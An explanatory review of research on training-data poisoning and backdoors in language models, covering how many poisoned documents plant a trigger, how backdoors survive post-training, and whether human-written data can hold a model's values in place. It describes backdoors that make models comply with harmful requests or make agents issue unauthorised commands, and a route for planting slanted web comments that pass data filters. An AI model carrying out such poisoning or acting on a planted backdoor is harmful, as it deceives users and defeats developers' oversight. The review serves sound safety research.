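# How small amounts of training data change language model behaviour, and whether a small human share can hold values in place

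## Training stages and what counts as a small amount of data

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It gets its abilities and habits from training, in which developers run it on a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. People wrote almost all of the text used to train early models, but other models now write a growing share. If a model learns mostly from AI-written text, can a small amount of human writing keep its values near what people intended? Values here are tendencies that a model shows across many ordinary requests, such as whether it deceives the user or when it refuses.

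Small amounts of data can change a model's behaviour, which gives some reason to hope that a small human-written share could hold its values in place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in language models. Other researchers have used about a thousand examples to make a raw model respond like an assistant. But an equally small AI-written share, whether an attacker added it or nobody noticed it, might steer a model away from those values in the same way. The outcome depends on the behaviour, the training stage, the rest of the data and what "small" means, since the word is used for amounts that differ by a factor of thousands.

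### The stages of training

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge general corpus. Training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good worked example because it documents every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

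Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, a mixture of the best pretraining data with mathematics, code, question answering and instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical, though the boundary is loose. Developers often reuse pretraining data at this stage. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it made up 60% of the midtraining mixture for one model, Zamba-v1.

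Everything after this is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning on prompts paired with answers, where the model is trained to predict only the tokens of the answer. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million such pairs for the 7-billion-parameter version of their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. These included 290 "identity prompts", or roughly one example in 7,800. They are presumably there to teach the model its name, so developers already rely on small numbers of examples. The team then used 200,000 pairs of answers for preference training, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

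In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating supplied ones. It writes several answers to a prompt, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning set had roughly 100,000 prompts. DeepSeek added a step in which it trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match their predictions.

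These late stages use little data compared with earlier training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects token counts for two open models. Olmo 3 7B had 45 billion tokens of post-training after about 6.1 trillion of earlier training, and SmolLM3 had 37.5 billion after 11.2 trillion. In both cases, the data that turned the model into an assistant made up less than 1% of the total.

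### How one example changes a model

Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its prediction error is usually measured by the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the training text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If the text instead continues with "Lyon", to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

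The training software then works out, for each of the model's billions of weights, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The weight update moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is small, at most 0.0003 in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, so a single update barely changes the model. The effect of a body of data is the sum of many such updates.

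Surprising examples change the weights more because they produce larger gradients. The model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This gradient is −0.01 for the expected "Paris" and −0.99 for the unexpected "Lyon", which is 99 times as large, and the chain rule carries this factor back through the network to the weights. Text that the model already predicts well therefore changes it very little, however much of it there is. A rare kind of document that the model predicts badly has far more influence than its share of the corpus would suggest, until the model has learned the pattern and the error shrinks.

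Most optimisers rescale the gradient before applying it, which weakens this comparison. Training software also averages the gradient over a large batch of examples before each update. Olmo 3 7B used about 4 million tokens per step, so a 1,700-token document would make up 0.04% of a batch. A small set of examples accumulates influence when its members are surprising in the same way. A thousand different random strings of digits are each very surprising, but they push the weights in different directions, so their effects largely cancel.

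Reinforcement learning trains a model on reward instead of prediction error. Ettinger and colleagues judge each answer relative to the others in its group, and they discard groups whose rewards are all identical because the gradient is zero. Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a case in which the same recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose midtraining had contained little worked reasoning. This suggests that early data can affect which behaviours later training is able to strengthen, though whether values behave like reasoning skills in this respect is an open question.

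### Four measures of "small"

A hypothetical fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples. People wrote 1,000 of them, each a 2,000-token essay, and a model wrote the other 99,000, each a 100-token answer. The software processes 100 examples per step, so one pass takes 1,000 steps.

| Measure of the human-written part | Essays shuffled among the rest | Essays all in one block |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
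| Fraction of examples | 1% | 1% |
| Fraction of tokens | 17% | 17% |
| Training steps that contain them | about 634 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |

Whether the human share counts as small depends on how it is measured. The human essays make up 1% of the training examples but 17% of the tokens, and after shuffling, almost two thirds of the weight updates include at least one of them. Which percentage better reflects their influence on training depends partly on the software, because some training code averages the loss over examples and some over tokens. The same essays equal about 0.00003% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain a model like Olmo 3.

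The published experiments differ just as widely in how much data they used. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and totalled 420,000, which was 0.00016% of the training tokens of their largest model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated about seven million synthetic documents about AI behaviour for each version of their experiment, and the documents they added made up roughly 1% of the training tokens. At the pretraining stage alone, that was 5 billion tokens, about 12,000 times as many as in the 250 documents. Both results can be quoted as proof that "a little data" changes a model, but they involve very different quantities.

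The number of training steps on poisoned data may matter separately from the number of poisoned samples. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total before it learned the behaviour. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that denser batches use up the samples in fewer updates.

A count should also reflect how much data the model actually processed. The pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) took 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, for a total of 210 billion tokens, or 9% of its 2.28-trillion-token corpus. If 250 documents had been spread evenly through the corpus, and the run had sampled evenly, the model would have processed about 23 of them. In fine-tuning, the size of the dataset can instead understate what the model processed. Ettinger and colleagues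 went through their set twice, so the model processed each example twice.

### Backdoors and dispositions

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A disposition is a tendency that shows across many ordinary prompts without a trigger. Tice and colleagues study something of this kind, which they call an "alignment prior". It is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a model draws on when a prompt casts it in a role such as "AI assistant". Values are dispositions, but much of the evidence that tiny amounts of data suffice to change a model's behaviour concerns backdoors.

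Clean data, which does not show the unwanted behaviour, almost never contains the trigger. It therefore produces hardly any gradient against the backdoor, and a developer can add a great deal of it without weakening the backdoor much. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work this out exactly for a toy classifier that sorts points into two classes. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α (the strength of the trigger) and relabels them. This changes accuracy on clean points only by an amount of order π², which is negligible when π is small. If the classifier is linear, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned points needs a trigger ten times stronger. The required strength grows only as π^(−1/4) if the classifier can learn a feature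 of its own, so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times stronger.

The theory explains why diluting poisoned data with clean data is a weak defence, but it doesn't fully explain why the number of poisoned points needed stayed nearly constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With a fixed number of poisoned points and twenty times the clean data, the toy model still needs a trigger about twice as strong, whereas the language models needed no adjustment over a range of that size. The toy model is also a single artificial neuron, which is much simpler than a language model.

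Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and receives one out of use since the nineteenth century. Afterwards, at most 10% of the model's answers to general questions from "Michael" had a nineteenth-century manner. When they mixed in 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names received modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the 600 examples, so nothing ties the old-fashioned manner to the name until the clean examples show the same task with other names and modern answers.

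Dispositions are nearly the opposite case, because a tendency to be honest, or to flatter, has to show itself on ordinary prompts, which make up the rest of the data. If the AI-written majority of a training set leans towards flattery, its gradients push the model towards flattery on the same requests where a human-written minority would have to counteract it. A backdoor result is therefore good evidence that a small AI-written share could plant a hidden exception in a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a small human-written share could hold the model's general values in place. It may be easier for a small share of data to plant such an exception than to protect those values.

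### Human anchors

A human anchor is human-written data or human judgment that developers keep in training so that the model's values stay near what people intended. It can take the form of documents, example answers or preference judgments. Developers use documents in pretraining and midtraining, where the model learns to predict text, including what people wrote about how to act. In fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, which people write to show how the assistant should reply. For preference judgments, a person compares two answers. Developers can train on those comparisons directly or use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. With a reward model, developers can use a modest number of human judgments to score a far larger number of answers that no person reads, but mistakes in those judgments carry over into the scores.

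The human share of training data can vary widely within one system, as it did in Olmo 3 Think. Its pretraining text was mostly natural. Some of its fine-tuning prompts came from people, including 83,054 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, but other models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers. Ettinger and colleagues built the preference pairs without asking people to compare answers, taking the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model. Fine-tuning objectives normally count only the tokens of the answer, so the human-written prompts set the topics, but the model was trained to predict AI-written text.

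## A backdoor from 250 poisoned documents

Until 2025, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. On that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because developers train them on more text, so the same percentage requires more poisoned documents. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues (UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich) tested whether a fixed number of documents could plant a backdoor regardless of model size. They found that 250 were enough for every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

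### The 72 models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 analysis of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data, which made eight combinations of size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

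Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data. If the attack works, the model produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its prompt and writes normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack. It does little harm compared with other backdoors, but it suits an experiment because researchers can measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

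The measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ )

where pₜ is the probability that a language model gives to token t. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens. Fluent text scores low and random text scores very high. The team had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant clearly degraded text.

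The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion. The perplexity figures below are approximate values from charts Anthropic published with the study.

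| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | One poisoned token in every | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although its poisoned share was more than twenty times that of the largest. If the share decided the outcome, the smallest model should have had the strongest. Its perplexity began to rise only about three quarters of the way through training, while that of the other three models began to rise at around the halfway point. With 500 documents the differences almost disappeared, and the four models finished with perplexities between roughly 355 and 460.

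The number of documents needed was therefore only roughly constant, and 250 looks close to the minimum for the smallest model. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs with enough poisoned documents for the attack to work, perplexity started to climb after the model had processed about 100 to 125 of them. The 600-million-parameter model needed somewhere between 150 and 250. So 100 documents may have been only slightly too few for the larger models.

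### Other behaviours and later training

To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop writing sensible text, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that keeps the output coherent but switches it from English to German after the trigger. They took a published copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its pretraining, and resumed training with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had processed the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

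The researchers then inserted batches made up entirely of poisoned examples at three points in Pythia's pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 steps. Four such batches gave the attack a high success rate at each point when the learning rate was the same. The model had processed four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first, but this did not make the backdoor harder to learn.

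The attack needs more poisoned examples in total when they are packed more densely into batches. The team measured this effect at densities of 10%, 25% and 50%, and the entirely poisoned batches are the extreme case. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples but produce only four weight updates. The 250 documents in the main experiment were scattered through billions of tokens, so almost all of them presumably fell in separate batches and contributed to nearly 250 updates. An attacker who posts documents on the web cannot control how they are batched, and Souly and colleagues do not expect the packing effect to matter in practice.

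In fine-tuning they tested a more harmful behaviour. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model that normally refuses harmful requests, and trained it to comply when the trigger was present. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Again the number of poisoned examples largely decided the result. To summarise the runs, the team fitted a curve:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

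where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. With 10 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 7% in a dataset of 100,000, so dilution does have some effect while the backdoor is half learned. With 50 poisoned examples it gives 86% in both. The team warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact form should not carry much weight.

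For every poisoned example, the team included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. All the remaining examples were harmless instructions. So when the dataset grew a hundredfold, the extra data was unrelated to harmful requests, and the number of refusals did not grow. The experiment shows that unrelated data dilutes a backdoor very little, but it did not test the effect of a hundred times as many refusals.

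The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. In a similar experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of all three sizes. In the datasets of 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its earlier value, because each example then changes the weights less.

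In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in an agent, a model that acts by issuing commands to a computer. Once the date reaches a chosen year, their backdoor makes a 4-billion-parameter model add an unauthorised command to the one the user asked for. They fine-tuned 161 models, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and most successes came with about 1,000 or more. This is again a threshold in the number of poisoned examples, but it is more than ten times the few dozen that were enough for Llama. The two experiments differ in behaviour, model and fine-tuning method, so it is unclear which difference raised the threshold.

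Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. In one configuration, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, even though they finished with almost the same training loss. A developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the difference. The amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so they are weaker evidence about dilution than the Llama runs, where it varied a hundredfold.

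The clean examples did teach the models not to issue the extra command without the trigger, which kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the backdoor issued the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When there were more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

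### Why dilution did so little

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract the backdoor. Poisoned text was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, but practically 100% of the training text that showed what follows the trigger. Adding another billion clean documents would reduce poisoned text's share of the whole dataset without changing its share of the text containing the trigger.

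This is an interpretation of the results. Souly and colleagues offer two narrower hypotheses. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would explain why packed batches are inefficient. That would not by itself explain why clean data between those updates makes so little difference. They also point out that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example. If extra clean data weakens a backdoor slightly, and a larger model learns the backdoor slightly faster, the two effects could roughly cancel and leave the number of poisoned documents needed nearly constant.

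The runs on half and twice the usual data help to separate these explanations because they change the amount of clean text but not the size of the model. Across that fourfold range, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Extra clean text must therefore have had little effect on its own, at least in the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, so there was little for sample efficiency to offset. Sample efficiency may still explain why the larger models seemed to learn from fewer poisoned documents than the smallest one.

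If this account is right, a small amount of data that directly opposes a backdoor should weaken it. The team tested this with examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had already learned to switch to German. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples cut it almost to zero. By contrast, mixing tens of thousands of ordinary questions and answers into the poisoned data had barely changed how many poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn the backdoor. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the opposing examples came after the poison and the ordinary ones were mixed in with it. Still, the content of clean data seems to matter far more than its volume.

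The order of the data matters too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, followed by up to 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. When the two kinds were shuffled together, the backdoor survived a comparable quantity of clean data. This is probably because clean examples change the weights that the backdoor relies on, even though they don't specifically oppose it, while later poisoned examples in a shuffled dataset reinforce it again. The effect of human-written data used only at the start of fine-tuning could fade in the same way, which would be a reason to spread that data through the whole run. However, no one has shown that general values fade as backdoors do.

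The decay was slower in pretraining. After five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowered the success rate by about the same amount. Backdoors that had all reached nearly perfect success decayed at different rates depending on how the team had mixed the poisoned data, and the team could not explain why.

Some of this clean training helped to hide the backdoor. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched language in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected this, but the response to the real trigger declined slowly. Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, as it did in the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

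### Limits of the finding

Souly and colleagues planted two simple behaviours in pretraining, gibberish and a change of language. Both are easy to detect in a model that has not been trained as an assistant. Backdoored compliance with harmful requests is harder to detect in such a model, because it has not learned to refuse them, and the team tested that behaviour only in fine-tuning. Anthropic notes that earlier work found that more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, were harder to plant than gibberish.

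No model in the main experiment had more than 13 billion parameters, and the amount of training text per parameter was low by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, while the Olmo 3 model of the same size trained on about 5.9 trillion, or roughly 840 per parameter. That is about 40 times the experiment's standard ratio, and the team varied the amount of data only fourfold for a model of fixed size. The explanation based on what follows the trigger suggests that 250 documents would still be enough at Olmo 3's ratio, but they could fall short if a very long run gives the model more time to forget the backdoor.

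The team also did not put their models through realistic post-training. They used German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training, and this largely removed the backdoor. The headline result is therefore about what a model has learned by the end of pretraining, which may differ from what users encounter.

### Survival through post-training

The earliest direct evidence on whether poisoning survives later training predates the 250-document result. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models as assistants and gave them preference training on helpfulness and safety. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and a second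 backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private instructions. The third attack had no trigger and shifted the model's preferences between named products or facts. The fourth, a backdoor for bypassing safety training, did not survive.

These were large doses, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses for the gibberish attack, which clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens), the lowest rate they tried. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents (168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (420,000 tokens). The two studies used different documents and measured success at different stages, yet in both the threshold for gibberish was between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. This is some reason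 to think that a dose not much above the minimum for planting this backdoor would also survive post-training.

The failure of the safety-bypassing backdoor fits the idea that opposing data matters most. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by safe answers, so it covers the same requests the backdoor was supposed to act on. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. In support of this, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers when the trigger was present.

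Backdoors planted later, in fine-tuning, have survived further training in some experiments but not in others. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models and found that they persisted through safety training, especially in larger models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor was created by poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) and had worked more than 90% of the time. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning of agents can erase a backdoor completely, weaken it, or leave it fully intact. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks seems to remove little of any backdoor that remains when it starts, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM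 Agent Post-Training* (2026). In one of its 7-billion-parameter models, the backdoor's success rate rose from 51% to 70% during that stage.

The most complete test so far follows the poison from pretraining to a working agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that write shell commands, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and a company's name in a file path in the other. A user's request could include the company's name in a file path without any action by the attacker.

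An attack on a prompt counted as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. By that measure, attacks on the final 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents from unpoisoned models.

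Post-training did not remove this backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and hardly changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model not having learned the format of a conversation by the end of pretraining. The result counts against the view that a backdoor fades when later data covers the same kind of request, because the clean fine-tuning data included tens of thousands of ordinary shell tasks. However, it may be that none of those tasks contained anything like the trigger.

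The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file-path trigger. The middle figure is the average of three runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so the trend is less smooth than it appears from the averages.

At smaller doses, Hu and colleagues' results do not show that a near-constant number of poisoned documents works across model sizes. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the final success rates in 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes, with each model trained on an amount of data suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the full dose varied between 3.8% and 20.0%, so chance could explain much of the difference. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents were short and totalled about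 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably planted the gibberish backdoor. With 250 documents, the rate was zero at every size.

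## Where the share of the data matters more than the count

Adding clean text weakens a backdoor very little, perhaps because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Three studies measured effects that, like values, appear without a trigger: a preference between two rival companies, memory for facts about people, and the general quality of a model's predictions. All three report the special data as a share of all the training data, but only the study of facts shows clearly that the share can matter more than the count. The results on company preferences fit the count better.

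### Slanted comments in pretraining data

Many web pages let anyone post a comment, and developers collect such pages for pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would reach a training set, then measured their effect on a model (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026).

The team found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most pretraining text. They inserted slanted comments into their own copies of the pages. About 72% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the quality filters from Olmo 3's data pipeline. Multiplying the three figures gives an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant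 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automated commenting software.

Slanted comments can also pass into AI-written data. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages this way, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the slanted claims.

To measure the effect on a model, the team trained language models of five sizes from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. In each poisoned run, some of the training data promoted one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the team wrote 60 short questions with slanted answers, such as a claim that Citroën's cars handle rough roads better. They put 40 into the training data, repeated as needed, and kept 20 for testing.

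The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favours the promoted company than to the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the score was than that of a clean model of the same size. The last column shows how much of this rise remained after fine-tuning, in points and as a fraction of the original rise.

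| Model size | Clean model's score | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | Remaining after fine-tuning (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 (14%) |

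Poisoning one token in a thousand was enough to move every model from almost no preference to favouring the promoted company more than 70% of the time. The numbers in the 0.1% column are about equal across models, but at 0.001% the shift in the largest model was almost four times that in the smallest, so the share alone does not decide the result.

The larger models trained on more text, so the same share gave them more poisoned tokens. A share of 0.001% came to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The shifts were much closer between runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens than between runs with the same share. About 260,000 tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although the larger model's share was ten times smaller. Across the fifteen runs in the table,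 the shift grows almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens until it levels off near 20 points.

The match is only approximate. About 520,000 tokens moved the largest model by 11.2 points, while 600,000 moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0, so dilution may have weakened the effect somewhat. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could hide part of that weakening. Still, the experiment fits a rule based on count at least as well as one based on share.

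The plateau probably occurred because the poison had so little variety. If a question and answer take about 50 tokens, each of the 40 pairs appeared about 13 times in the smallest dose and about 26,000 times in the largest. After the first few hundred repetitions, the model may have had little left to learn from them.

This preference had no trigger, but it behaved much like a backdoor, perhaps because ordinary web text seldom compares Citroën with Renault and so contained little competing evidence.

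Fine-tuning affected these models very differently from the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unpoisoned chat and safety data from Olmo 3. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the three doses left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so a hundredfold difference in poison no longer mattered. The clean models' scores varied by about five points across sizes after fine-tuning, so shifts this small are hard to distinguish from noise. When the team removed the labels that made the poison look like a conversation, the two largest models kept essentially none of the shift.

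By contrast, the backdoor became much more effective after fine-tuning, and larger models kept it better. The reason for the difference is unclear. Fine-tuning on chat data may change how a model handles comparisons in general, even if the data never mentions the companies in question, but leave its response to an unseen trigger unchanged. If so, later training is more likely to change a disposition that a model learns only in pretraining than it is to change a backdoor. That would weaken the case for a human anchor that developers use only in pretraining, though the models here were small and a preference between car makers is very different from a value.

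### A critical share for learning facts

The clearest evidence that the share matters more than the count comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on educational web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in sentences whose order and wording change each time. They tested the models by giving them the start of a sentence, such as one about where a person was born, and checking whether they completed the fact exactly.

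They trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up different shares of the data. These are averages over three runs:

| Share of tokens from biographies | Facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model memorised almost nothing when the share was below about 25%. In a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, memorisation rose even more abruptly, from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%. The team saw similar jumps in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using fewer biographies and shorter runs.

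In these runs, a higher share also meant more repetitions, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Gu and colleagues therefore held the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times as long. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times but still recalled almost none of them. At a share of 45%, it had recalled more than half of the facts after seeing each biography only about 450 times.

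Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount of information, about two bits per parameter according to earlier measurements. Training lowers the average loss, so a well-trained model should use its capacity where it lowers that average most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that are worth most for their weight.

Suppose the biographies make up a share r of the data, and each fact accounts for a fraction p of the predictions in them. Using one more bit of capacity to store a fact lowers the overall loss by r × p. Using it for patterns in web text lowers the loss by (1 − r) × s(M), where M is the model's capacity and s(M) is what one more bit is worth on web text. Storing facts is worthwhile only when

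r × p > (1 − r) × s(M)

All the biographies are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at about the same point, and recall therefore jumps instead of rising gradually. Below that point, the model does best by using its capacity to learn more about web text, even if it has room for every biography. More training at the same share doesn't change either side of the inequality. In practice, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r while r was above 40%, then at least exponentially as r fell further.

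The critical share is smaller for a larger model, because such a model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from each further bit. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, one more bit is worth αA × M^(−α−1). When r is small, this gives

critical share ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

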